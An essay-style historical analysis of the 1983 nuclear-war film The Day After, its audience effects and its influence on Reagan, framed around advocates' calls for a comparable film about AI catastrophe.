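# The Day After (1983) as a model for a film about AI catastrophe

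## The 1983 film and the call for an AI equivalent

*The Day After* is an American television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people, and its admirers say it helped turn President Ronald Reagan towards arms control. Some people who warn of an AI catastrophe now see the film as a model and call for "a Day After for AI". They think the public and its leaders have heard of the danger but do not feel it, much as people in 1983 knew about nuclear war but avoided thinking about it. They argue that a film with the same reach could move governments to act before a disaster forces them to.

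### The film and its makers

The story follows people in and around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, with 150 nuclear missile silos nearby. Radio and television reports in the background describe a crisis in Germany. East Germany blockades West Berlin, NATO forces try to break through, and the fighting spreads until both sides use nuclear weapons. Families on their farms and in their gardens see American missiles launch from the silos. Soviet warheads then destroy Kansas City. Russell Oakes, a doctor played by Jason Robards, walks to the hospital in Lawrence and treats the wounded while radiation sickness slowly kills him. A farmer, Jim Dahlberg, shelters his family in the cellar and survives the attack, but squatters later kill him on his land. At the end, Oakes weeps in the ruins of his house, and a stranger who has camped there comforts him. The film closes with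 text stating that a real nuclear war would be worse.

*'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how Americans received the film, traces the idea to Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures. Before Reagan became president, Stoddard saw *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, and wanted a drama about nuclear war. Edward Hume, a veteran television writer, wrote the script, and Nicholas Meyer, who had just made *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan*, directed it. In *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, a 2023 episode of the StarTalk podcast, Meyer recalled that he was the third director ABC asked. He was on his psychoanalyst's couch trying to talk his way out of the job, he said, when the analyst remarked that this was where they would find out who he really was.

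Stoddard wanted to show ordinary Americans and "what their lives would be like after a nuclear war" rather than bunkers and war rooms, so the film was set in the Midwest. Overpeck points out that New York or Los Angeles would have been equally plausible targets, but Kansas allowed the film-makers to show the deaths of farmers, airmen and a bride-to-be, people whom conservative viewers would recognise as their own. No character voices a political opinion about nuclear weapons.

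Meyer deliberately kept the film plain. He avoided famous actors where he could, used very little music and did not try for beautiful photography. He explained why in the Los Angeles Times' *The three filmmakers who saved the world* (2023): "if I made a good movie, nobody would talk about the subject". He wanted "a kind of public service announcement" about what a nuclear war might look like. He also limited the horror, because viewers who found it unbearable could change the channel.

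The film does not make clear who fired first. The Defense Department had offered tanks, helicopters and other help on condition that the script blame the Soviet Union, and the film-makers refused. Meyer told StarTalk that leaving the question open was the whole point, because nobody would be around afterwards to ask it. ABC, however, cut a reference to the Pershing II, an American intermediate-range missile about to be deployed in West Germany.

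The film was only partly apolitical, though Stoddard described it that way. Some officials in the Reagan administration had said that Americans could survive a nuclear war with fairly simple precautions, and Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Hume's list of research sources, which Overpeck examined, included Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* and a congressional report that doubted whether any plan to help survivors would work, but nothing that supported the officials' optimism. The filmmakers had a view about which facts mattered, which is relevant to anyone who takes the film as a model of simply showing people the facts.

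### The broadcast and the panel

ABC was nervous about the project. It cut a planned four-hour miniseries to a single evening and kept its list of advertisers secret because it feared conservative critics would press them to withdraw. Meyer remembers the sponsors walking out, but Overpeck found that ABC eventually sold every slot, though reportedly for less than the $135,000 it first asked for thirty seconds. Meyer says the film aired only because Stoddard threatened to resign.

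The dispute over the film publicised it more than any advertising did. Supporters of the nuclear freeze, the American campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties. Conservatives denounced the film before they had seen it. Tens of millions more people watched than anyone had expected. Meyer believes the controversy drew this audience, and Overpeck broadly agrees.

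About 38.5 million households tuned in to *The Day After*, giving it a rating of 46 and a share of 62. This means that 46% of all American households with a television set watched the film, as did 62% of those with a set switched on at the time. Together, these figures imply that about three-quarters of television households were watching something that evening. The usual figure of 100 million viewers implies about 2.6 viewers per household. A lower estimate of "over 80 million" also appears in the research literature, and implies about 2.1.

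On either count, it was the most-watched television film to that date. The final episode of the comedy series *M\*A\*S\*H* drew a larger audience in 1983, nearly 106 million people.

Straight after the film, ABC broadcast a live 90-minute edition of its discussion programme *Viewpoint*, hosted by the journalist Ted Koppel. Secretary of State George Shultz spoke first, from his living room, and said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, which had been the basis of American policy for decades. Koppel then turned to a panel: the astronomer Carl Sagan, the former cabinet members Henry Kissinger and Robert McNamara, the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, and Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor.

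The panellists disagreed. Sagan said the reality would be much worse than the film, and compared the arms race to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one with nine thousand matches and the other with seven thousand. Buckley defended deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by keeping the ability to retaliate with devastating force. Kissinger called the film "simple-minded" and complained that it would encourage the country to make policy by frightening itself. The last third of the programme went to questions from the audience, some of whom had taken notes during the film. Overpeck describes them as calm and well informed, rather than hysterical, as conservatives had feared, or converted to disarmament, as campaigners had hoped. However, people who come to a television studio to question Kissinger are unlikely to be representative of the country.

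### "A Day After for AI"

The best-known advocates of an AI equivalent are Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit known for criticising social media. They date the idea to "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave in early 2023 to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. They released the talk as a podcast that March, and on its page (Center for Humane Technology, *The AI Dilemma*, 2023) they recommended both the film and the Koppel panel.

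The panel discussion mattered at least as much to Harris and Raskin as the film. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris asked near the end of the talk who in the room knew *The Day After* (about half did), summarised it briefly and played a clip of the discussion. He praised the broadcast for opening up to democratic debate a decision that otherwise lay with a few defence officials in each country. He compared those officials to the "five people at five companies" who were deciding about AI. Raskin then asked the audience to imagine a televised national discussion between the heads of the main laboratories, safety experts and civic figures. As a policy, they asked for companies to slow the public release of new models. They have called for a film much more explicitly since then.

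In March 2026 Harris and Raskin spoke to the producers of *The AI Doc*, a new documentary in which both appear. Raskin said at the start of the conversation, published as Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, that the two had been saying since the 2023 talk that "we need a Day After for AI". Harris discussed the argument in more detail that April in an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris (no relation), and The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript. Tristan Harris made a factual error in each conversation, though neither does much harm to the reasoning. In March he called *The Day After* the most-watched television event in history, and in April he said it aired on a Tuesday, when it aired on a Sunday.

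That reasoning starts from Harris's claim that everyone in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests, but had pushed the consequences of escalation out of mind because they were too dreadful to contemplate. Meyer describes the same paradox, and told StarTalk about a general on Fidel Castro's staff for whom the Cuban missile crisis had not been real until he saw the film. On this view, a vivid picture mainly makes people face what they already know.

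Raskin wants a moment in which "all mammals feel the same thing at the same time". The timing is essential to the argument because Harris wants to create common knowledge, a term he takes from the psychologist Steven Pinker for something that everyone knows, knows that others know, and knows that others know they know. He contrasts this with private worry, which he compares to seeing COVID coming while everyone nearby carried on as normal. Many people who hear his warnings reply that they already knew it all, but they do nothing because they do not know that their neighbours know it too.

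A film could have a political effect without changing anyone's opinion, provided that viewers learned something about each other. Suppose that 600 people in a town of 1,000 are worried about AI, and that each will speak up only if at least 300 others seem likely to join in. If each believes that only 100 people are worried, nobody speaks. If a public event then reveals the 600 to one another, all of them can speak up, though none has changed their mind about AI. Viewers would also need to know that others had seen the film, so a large audience is not enough. A hundred million people who stream a film alone over two years may learn as much from it as the viewers of 1983 did, but they will not go to work on Monday knowing that everybody else has seen it.

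The argument then moves from common knowledge to public pressure. Harris says that people inside the AI laboratories asked him to get governments to impose safeguards, and that officials in Washington then told him they could not act until the public demanded it. He also says that after a screening of *The AI Doc*, a coach to top executives at a major AI company reported that such people tend to agree about the danger and then ask what they could do about it alone. If that is right, decision-makers already tend to accept the warnings, and another report addressed to them will achieve little. According to Harris, mass public pressure is the one thing all sides said they needed.

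This pressure is supposed to give leaders room to agree with one another. Harris wants international limits, above all a ban on what he calls closed-loop recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would run its own experiments and repeatedly rewrite itself without human involvement. He answers the objection that rivals will never accept such limits by citing times when rivals cooperated on survival: the Indus water treaty between India and Pakistan, and Soviet and American work on smallpox vaccination during the Cold War.

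He thinks AI is harder in one respect. Each nuclear power could assume that the other did not want to destroy all life, which gave them some common ground. But a developer who believes someone will build a dangerous AI anyway can tell himself that building it first does no extra harm. Common knowledge of the danger would also have to overcome that fatalism, which would be hard for a film to achieve.

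Advocates see a film as a way to get some of the political effect of a catastrophe without the catastrophe, though they do not claim that it would be enough. Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that the world will get either "a Chernobyl", a disaster that makes governments clamp down, or enough foresight to put safeguards in place beforehand. Sam Harris was gloomier and thought a disaster on that scale might be the best outcome still available, since it was hard to see what else would bring China and the United States to the table. *The Day After* "wasn't the magic bullet that solved everything", Tristan Harris said in the March conversation with the Center for Humane Technology's guests, but an example of how a film can "nudge the world in a different direction".

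### Other advocates

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and nuclear weapons, goes further. Its press release in *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023) states flatly that *The Day After* changed Reagan's mind and led him to sign the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In 2023 the institute gave its annual award to Stoddard, Hume and Meyer, and to Walter Parkes and Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames*, a 1983 thriller about a teenager who hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to *Future of Life Award*, the award goes to people who made the world much better and received little recognition for it, and each winner receives $50,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

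The Future of Life Institute announced the award's winners in *Save the EU AI Act* (2023), a newsletter that also pressed for strong regulation in Europe's AI law. In an essay that same month, Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on the future, presented the film as one of many examples of art changing policy, according to a summary reposted by Salisbury CND (2023), a British anti-nuclear group.

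The choice of *WarGames* introduces a second way a film can matter, by influencing a single powerful viewer. Lasker, whose parents were friends of the Reagans, told StarTalk that the president saw the film at Camp David on its opening weekend and described the plot to his generals, who looked into it and confirmed that such a thing could happen. The institute credits that screening with the first presidential directive on computer security, issued eighteen months later. If the story is accurate, the film had its effect without common knowledge or public pressure. Accounts of *The Day After* often fail to separate its effect on Reagan from its effect on its 100 million viewers, though evidence for one is little evidence for the other.

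Effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, are more guarded in their enthusiasm. In one online exchange about using realistic fiction to convey the risks of AI, a participant offered *The Day After* as one example that probably deserved little weight. Another objected that Reagan had feared nuclear war for years before he saw the film. A third thought fiction was a weak way to persuade people and preferred an ongoing documentary series about real failures, such as a driverless lorry hitting a family car.

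The case for an AI equivalent therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether the film changed what people thought should happen to nuclear weapons, or how much they thought about the issue. The second is whether it changed Reagan's policy, or only upset him when he was already moving in that direction. The third is whether anyone can show the public an AI catastrophe in the same way, since nuclear war, as the *AI Doc* producer Daniel Kwan told Harris and Raskin, has one obvious worst case to put on screen.

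## Whether the film changed public opinion

Most researchers who studied the audience of *The Day After* found that Americans thought more about nuclear war and pictured it more grimly for a few weeks, but barely changed their views on what to do about nuclear weapons. People who skipped the film changed in many of the same ways as people who watched it, so the argument around the broadcast may have influenced people more than the broadcast did.

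### What both sides expected

Nuclear freeze campaigners had expected far more from the film. Their movement lacked momentum in the autumn of 1983 because the Senate had recently defeated a freeze resolution, and they saw the film as publicity they could never have afforded. According to Overpeck, one activist boasted to the *New York Times* that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

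Conservatives feared that the film would change public opinion, as activists expected. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". The White House official Kevin Hopkins (1983) told a senior Reagan adviser in a memo that the film could significantly affect public opinion. In an attached draft newspaper article, Hopkins wrote that the film's promoters hoped to terrify the public into demanding a halt to the American nuclear weapons programme and might at least partly succeed.

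Freeze groups began preparing in late summer. They passed around bootleg copies of the film and sent local volunteers kits for organising viewing parties, with discussion guides adapted from material ABC had helped produce. One discussion question was whether Americans worry about too many things that never happen. The organisers wanted to look like ordinary patriotic citizens, and one proposed the American flag as the emblem for the effort. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. In Lawrence, more than 500 people came to a candlelight vigil.

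The campaigners also set up a telephone line, 800-NUCLEAR, which offered callers a free kit on writing to Congress and joining a local freeze group. ABC refused to advertise the line during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. Other hotlines were available to distraught viewers, and doctors kept the following day free, but few people needed them. An operator in Washington told a reporter that callers seemed thoughtful rather than panicked.

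The film upset people, though perhaps not for long. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, gave mood questionnaires to 37 viewers just before and after they watched it. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility rose too. When 19 of the viewers repeated the questionnaires 72 hours later, their scores had returned roughly to where they began. The sample was very small and unrepresentative, since the researchers recruited half of it at a Unitarian church and about a third of the viewers were already active in groups concerned with nuclear war. Still, men's anxiety rose by 11 points, less than the 14-point rise among men in an older experiment who watched a film about woodworking accidents. A strong immediate reaction is therefore weak evidence that a film has had a lasting effect, and campaigners who want to use that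 reaction may have only a few days.

### What the surveys found

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or defence, and no new campaign against nuclear weapons followed. The one surprise was that Reagan benefited from a rally effect, the tendency of people to support their leader when they feel threatened. Overpeck notes that *Time* magazine reported a poll with a similar result. After watching the film, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies and fewer thought a nuclear war was likely.

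The rally effect makes some sense, because the film showed a catastrophe without proposing a policy, and Secretary of State Shultz came on air afterwards to say that the government was already working to prevent one. Film-makers who leave the remedy open, as Meyer did, risk strengthening support for the existing policy.

These polls record only net movement. If some viewers came to support the freeze while others rallied to Reagan, the polls could have shown little change. In a 1985 study, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman avoided this problem by using a survey that questioned the same people before and after the broadcast. They too found that people's attitudes changed less than how much they knew and thought about the issue. Viewers became much more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and the chances of rebuilding the country. Less-educated viewers showed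 the largest increases in worry and in time spent thinking about nuclear war. Those who had read newspaper articles on the subject or discussed it with others also thought about it more.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, compared these results with those of many other researchers, whose studies ranged from national polls to tests of a single classroom, conducted minutes to months after the broadcast. Fiske cited more than a dozen reports on policy preferences, none of which found an effect. A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had found much the same pattern, with more anxiety but no change in policy preferences.

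A drama with the opposite politics changed opinion no more than *The Day After* did. In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. William Adams, one of the researchers behind the 1983 telephone surveys, surveyed viewers before and after the series. According to EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, 49% of the sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job beforehand, and 50% of those questioned again thought so afterwards.

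In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) argued that the polls had given a misleading picture because they asked mainly about government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards, on a much wider range of subjects. They found substantial changes in how much nuclear war was on people's minds, how they felt about it, and whether they expected or wanted to survive one. After the film, people were also more likely to say that they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched it.

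The best evidence that the film roused anyone is that more people said they meant to try to make a difference, but they also felt less able to do so than before. Schofield and Pavelchak described the reactions overall as "depressive in nature". Fiske, drawing on several earlier studies, had reported no change in people's sense of political efficacy, meaning their belief that their own actions could affect events. A fall in efficacy is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one survey.

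Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched. Another research team, whose work Fiske reviewed, also attributed the temporary rise in salience to the media fuss rather than the film. Non-viewers had seen the magazine covers, heard the arguments at work and perhaps received a warning from their child's school. Comparing viewers with non-viewers therefore misses any effect that the event had on both. The telephone surveys on the night began after weeks of public controversy, so their "before" figures may already have included some of the effect.

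The viewing parties, outraged columns and televised debate that the film prompted may have had more effect than the film itself. A producer who copied only the film might therefore have less influence on public opinion.

### Why opinion had little room to move

By 1982 polls showed that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze. Fiske puts support for a freeze by both superpowers at 77%, with little difference between men and women, rich and poor, or young and old. If the film had won over one in ten of the remaining 23%, or about four million adults, support would have risen only to a little over 79%. Two ordinary polls of a thousand people each could easily have missed that change.

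This ceiling cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers also found no change in views on defence spending or in trust in the country's leaders, and there is no sign of a similar consensus on either. Support for the freeze also came with a reservation that the film did not address. About as many Americans doubted that the Soviet Union would honour such a treaty as supported one. If the main obstacle to a policy is doubt that the other side will comply, showing the disaster more vividly will not remove that doubt.

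Fear of nuclear war was also high before the film aired. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged the results of many polls and found that the share of Americans who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable peaked in 1982, at about 40%, and was slightly lower in 1983. The averages mix questions with different wordings and time spans, so a difference of a point or two means little. Pollsters for *Time* repeated one question in the same words, which makes its results easier to compare. In June 1983, 51% of respondents said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. The figure was 59% in late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after the film. If the shootdown caused most of the rise between June and September, it increased public worry far more than the film did.

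The same polls do show a small effect of the film on salience. In a survey on 8 December, 18% of respondents named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, twice the average for the year, but 52% named the economy. Tristan Harris describes the public before the film as people who knew about the danger and avoided thinking about it. That was roughly right for about half the country. In a 1981 *Newsweek* poll, 47% said that they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds. The film interrupted this avoidance, but Fiske reports that the extra attention faded within several weeks.

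Even while attention to the film lasted, it moved people in different directions. Fiske explains that when an issue becomes more salient, people's existing reactions to it tend to become stronger. Overpeck describes a television news programme that followed two families with opposite views. The Levys, who supported deterrence, dismissed the film as propaganda meant to stop Americans defending themselves, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face for the complacent. Both families thought the film was against deterrence, and both came away surer of what they already believed. Advocates of a similar film therefore need to know what the audience already thinks, since the film will probably amplify that.

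### Fear without a remedy

Some freeze campaigners had worried all along that the film might only depress people. Josh Baran, who handled the media for anti-nuclear groups, hoped it would be "a kick in the pants" but feared it would leave 60 million viewers miserable and passive.

Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists held only somewhat stronger opinions than the average American. They stood out because they thought about nuclear war often and believed they could help to prevent it. *The Day After* gave viewers plenty of reason to think about nuclear war but no reason to believe they could help to prevent it. Similarly, a study of American high-school seniors, which Powell discusses, found that students who often worried about nuclear war tended to take more interest in politics, while those who thought annihilation likely and humanity's prospects poor tended to take less.

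*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) predicted that viewers would be less inclined to work against nuclear war after the film, because it frightened them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. The researchers tested 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast and gave questionnaires to another 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. Non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, perhaps because the publicity made them think about the subject without the film's grim images. Most other studies did not find this. Neither result shows that fear weakened anyone's intention to act, and in Schofield and Pavelchak's household survey, intentions to act rose even as people's sense of efficacy apparently fell.

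Experiments suggest that the answer depends partly on the audience. McClenney and colleagues compared frightening messages about nuclear arms control with messages that gave plain information or encouraged people to believe they could make a difference. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. In a separate study by the same researchers, seeing a film about nuclear war did not significantly affect how people responded to the threat.

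There is little evidence that fear without a remedy makes people give up. There is better support for the weaker claim that fear alone leaves people intending to act but with little idea how. Fiske advised campaigners to pair any frightening message with an action that an ordinary person can take and can believe will work. The 800-NUCLEAR line was an attempt to do this, though writing to a congressman probably seemed inadequate against the threat of nuclear war. ABC's 48-hour ban also kept the advertisement off the air while feelings were strongest. If those 19 viewers were typical, many people had calmed down by the time ABC would have accepted it.

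### What the surveys could have missed

Defenders of the film can fairly reply that policy opinions are the wrong test, because if nearly everyone already supported a freeze, the movement needed people to act on that support. The film did prompt some activity. ABC received about a thousand calls, most of them favourable, and the White House took a day to count the calls it received. People also rang the toll-free number and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility. But according to Fiske, most of these people wanted information rather than a way to take part, and the government and the media never received a flood of calls and letters.

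Surveys can also miss slow change. Six months after the broadcast, a high-school senior told the *New York Times* that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote, and that the film probably had something to do with it. Another student called the film a flop that his friends had soon tired of discussing. In polls that Powell compares, the share of Americans who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53% in March 1982 to 63% in November 1985. The film may have contributed to this rise, but a gradual effect is hard to demonstrate or rule out because Carl Sagan's warnings of a "nuclear winter", which reached the public three weeks before the broadcast, may have contributed too.

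Overpeck accepts that the film had little impact on opinion about the freeze and thinks the debate shaped the film more than the reverse. He still counts it as a success for democracy, because more than half of American adults watched a drama that contradicted official reassurances about surviving a nuclear war, and many then argued about it, joined groups or marched. By this standard, a film can be worth making even if it changes no one's opinion. Harris and Raskin set a higher standard, because they want public pressure strong enough to change what governments do.

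Their argument about common knowledge is harder to test with this research, which mostly concerns what people themselves thought, felt and intended. To test it, researchers would have had to ask people before and after the film how many of their neighbours shared their fears. Americans in 1983 may already have known that many others did, since the polls were public and hundreds of thousands of people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York the year before. And if viewers had discovered that night that they were part of a worried majority, they should have felt more able to change things, but the household survey found that people felt less able.

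## Whether the film changed Reagan and arms control

*The Day After* upset Reagan when he watched it in October 1983, but it probably did little to change his policy. He had already said in public that nobody could win a nuclear war, and almost two years earlier he had proposed what became the core of the INF Treaty. The film may have added to the alarm that led him to speak more gently to the Soviet Union in January 1984, but it is much harder to connect to the treaty he signed nearly four years later.

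### The case for a turning point in 1983

Popular accounts often credit the film with helping to end the Cold War. Brian Lowry of CNN wrote in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* that it "almost surely" did. David Craig, a television producer turned professor who wrote a book about the film, argues more fully in *'The Day After'* (2023) that it was one of several shocks that hit Reagan within three months.

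In September 1983 the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people. In late October a suicide bomber killed American marines in Beirut, and Reagan ordered the invasion of Grenada the same week. In early November NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet leaders who feared a real attack put forces on alert. On 18 November Reagan's defence chiefs briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. Craig argues that these events, together with the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

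In her 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*, the political scientist Beth Fischer had dated the change to the same months. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, Fischer counted both the film and Able Archer among the causes. The timing is this argument's strongest point. Gorbachev cannot explain the change, because Reagan gave a notably conciliatory speech on 16 January 1984, fourteen months before Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader.

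The shocks could have reinforced one another. The film shows a war that grows out of a crisis over Berlin, with nobody clearly to blame. Able Archer suggested that a real war could start through a misunderstanding, and the briefing gave Reagan the official version of what he had already watched. Craig accepts that Reagan privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and that the administration still sent Pershing II missiles to Europe after the broadcast, so he does not claim that the film turned a warmonger into a pacifist.

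But these shocks came so close together that their timing cannot show which of them mattered. HuffPost's *Able Archer 83* describes a book by Nate Jones that puts the exercise at the centre of Reagan's change of mind, and some direct testimony supports this. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled of Reagan that "it did bother him" to read that Soviet leaders thought he might strike first. The report came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain.

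The Able Archer story has problems too. Reagan was visiting Japan and South Korea at the time and did not know of any danger, according to the Heritage Foundation's review of two books on the exercise. Craig writes that the Soviet Union came within seconds of starting a world war, but historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

### From the first offer to the treaty

The INF Treaty took six years from proposal to signature. Lawrence Wittner describes most of the steps in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, and Reagan's speeches and diary cover others.

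| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantles its own intermediate-range missiles. He later calls this the zero option. |
| 17 April 1982 | Reagan says that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to develop defences against missiles. He also shelves the zero option and proposes equal numbers of missiles on each side. |
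| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* at Camp David. |
| 18 November 1983 | Reagan hears the war-plan briefing and talks to Secretary of State Shultz about new channels to Moscow. |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film. |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators leave the talks on intermediate-range missiles. |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan says that the two countries share an interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. |
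| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes the Soviet leader. |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva and jointly declare that a nuclear war cannot be won. |
| October 1986 | They discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik but fail to agree. |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev offers a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles, without limits on SDI. |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty. |

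The treaty closely resembled Reagan's 1981 offer. According to a background paper in the Reagan Library, he had been ready to give up the Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles in return for the Soviet SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5 missiles. By March 1983 he had also shown that he would accept less than he had first asked for. The film came out later that year, so it cannot have caused either step.

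Relations did not improve straight after the broadcast either. Three days later, the Soviet Union broke off the missile talks in protest at the coming American deployment, according to the notes to Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 23 November 1983. Reagan pressed on with the deployment because he believed it would force Soviet negotiators to return to the talks. His first important decision after seeing the film therefore went against the anti-nuclear campaigners.

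### What Reagan wrote at the time

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983. In his *Diary Entry* for that day he called it "powerfully done" and wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising slots, and said he could see why. He could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the country must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

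Retellings of Reagan's diary entry about the film often stop at the word "depressed". Craig quotes only that part, and Aza Raskin also left out Reagan's comment about needing a deterrent when he told the story in 2026. Without that comment, Reagan seems to be having second thoughts about his policy. In the full entry, he concludes that the US must maintain a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, two aims he was already pursuing.

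Reagan had combined the same aims eighteen months earlier. In his radio address of 17 April 1982 he said that nobody could win a nuclear war, and told those who protested against it "I'm with you". According to Wittner, he told reporters the same about winning a nuclear war that spring. In the address he also argued that the United States had to rebuild its forces, and rejected a freeze because he said it would lock in a Soviet advantage. So he already believed that a nuclear war could not be won before he saw the film, though the film may have made him feel it more strongly.

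Reagan next spoke about arms control on the radio twelve days after he saw the film, in his *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction* (1983). He said that no issue concerned him more or took up more of his time, and that his government had negotiated in good faith but others were frustrating it. He showed no sign yet that the film had changed his mind about arms control.

The size of the television audience cannot explain Reagan's reaction either, because he watched the film six weeks before the public did. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) nevertheless includes him among the more than 100 million Americans who tuned in. In his *Diary Entry* for 20 November 1983, the day of the broadcast, Reagan wrote that he had watched an Errol Flynn film, *Robin Hood*, that afternoon, though he might still have watched ABC in the evening.

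Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, is the most revealing document because it brings together most of the things that supposedly changed him. He wrote that he and Shultz had discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to assure them nobody in Washington intended to attack them, though "without being in any way soft on them". He called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda but wrote that the administration would "take it over" and use it to argue for existing policy. He then described the war-plan briefing as "a most sobering experience".

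In this entry, Reagan connects his wish to reassure Moscow with Soviet fears. He mentions the film only as a public relations problem. Five weeks after the film, he may have been thinking about nuclear war more vividly because of it without realising. But anyone who credits the film with the opening to Moscow is inferring a connection that Reagan did not make.

Craig quotes Reagan as saying that the events in the briefing paralleled those in the film. The remark comes from Reagan's 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, not his diary, so he did link the two in retrospect. But the film did not prompt the briefing. Reagan wrote in the diary that the chiefs had been working on the plan for two years, after he asked for it in October 1981. He had also already received a briefing on the war plan in 1982, just before a large command exercise. The National Security Archive published a detailed outline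 of that earlier briefing in *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*.

### How the White House used the film

Administration officials planned their response before the public could react. In his memo of 3 November to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers, Hopkins set out a plan to limit the damage from the film and, if possible, turn it to the White House's advantage. He urged Meese and the president to watch it soon if they had not already, apparently unaware that Reagan had seen it more than three weeks before.

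Hopkins wanted Reagan to speak on national television for five minutes immediately before the film, so that he could reach nearly everyone about to watch without attracting a larger audience to it. In the draft speech, Reagan would have described the American proposals for fewer missiles and blamed the Soviet Union for rejecting them. He would have told viewers that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze, because both sides would keep thousands of warheads. He would then have presented SDI as the hope that such an attack might one day be impossible, with deterrence keeping the peace until then.

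In the draft newspaper article, Hopkins told conservatives not to sneer at the dialogue, attack ABC or argue with Carl Sagan about how much damage a nuclear war would do. He said they should admit that such a war would end civilisation and that nobody could win it, then move the argument on to how to prevent one. He thought the film was "a remarkable opportunity" to do this.

Hopkins also showed how easily the same story could support the other side. In his version, Reagan declares a freeze and cancels the Pershing II deployment the day after the broadcast. This emboldens the Soviets to blockade West Berlin, and the war unfolds much as in the film. The example is unfair to the freeze campaigners, because Hopkins imagined America stopping alone. Still, Meyer had kept the causes of his war vague, which made it easy for Hopkins to supply his own.

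Reagan did not give the speech. Instead, Shultz appeared after the film and told viewers that America had nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them, and that the administration wanted both sides to have fewer. Overpeck reports that two days later Reagan called the film "well-handled" but said "it didn't say anything we didn't already know". Everyone agreed that nuclear war would be horrible, he added, "which is why we're doing what we're doing". He had used almost the same words in his diary on the 18th when he wrote down the plan.

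Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* reads that diary entry as Reagan's own view of the film. This goes a little too far, because Reagan was recording what the administration would say about the film, which may not be what he thought of it. His entry of 10 October is better evidence of his own view, since he wrote about the need for a deterrent before Hopkins or Shultz had any plan to promote.

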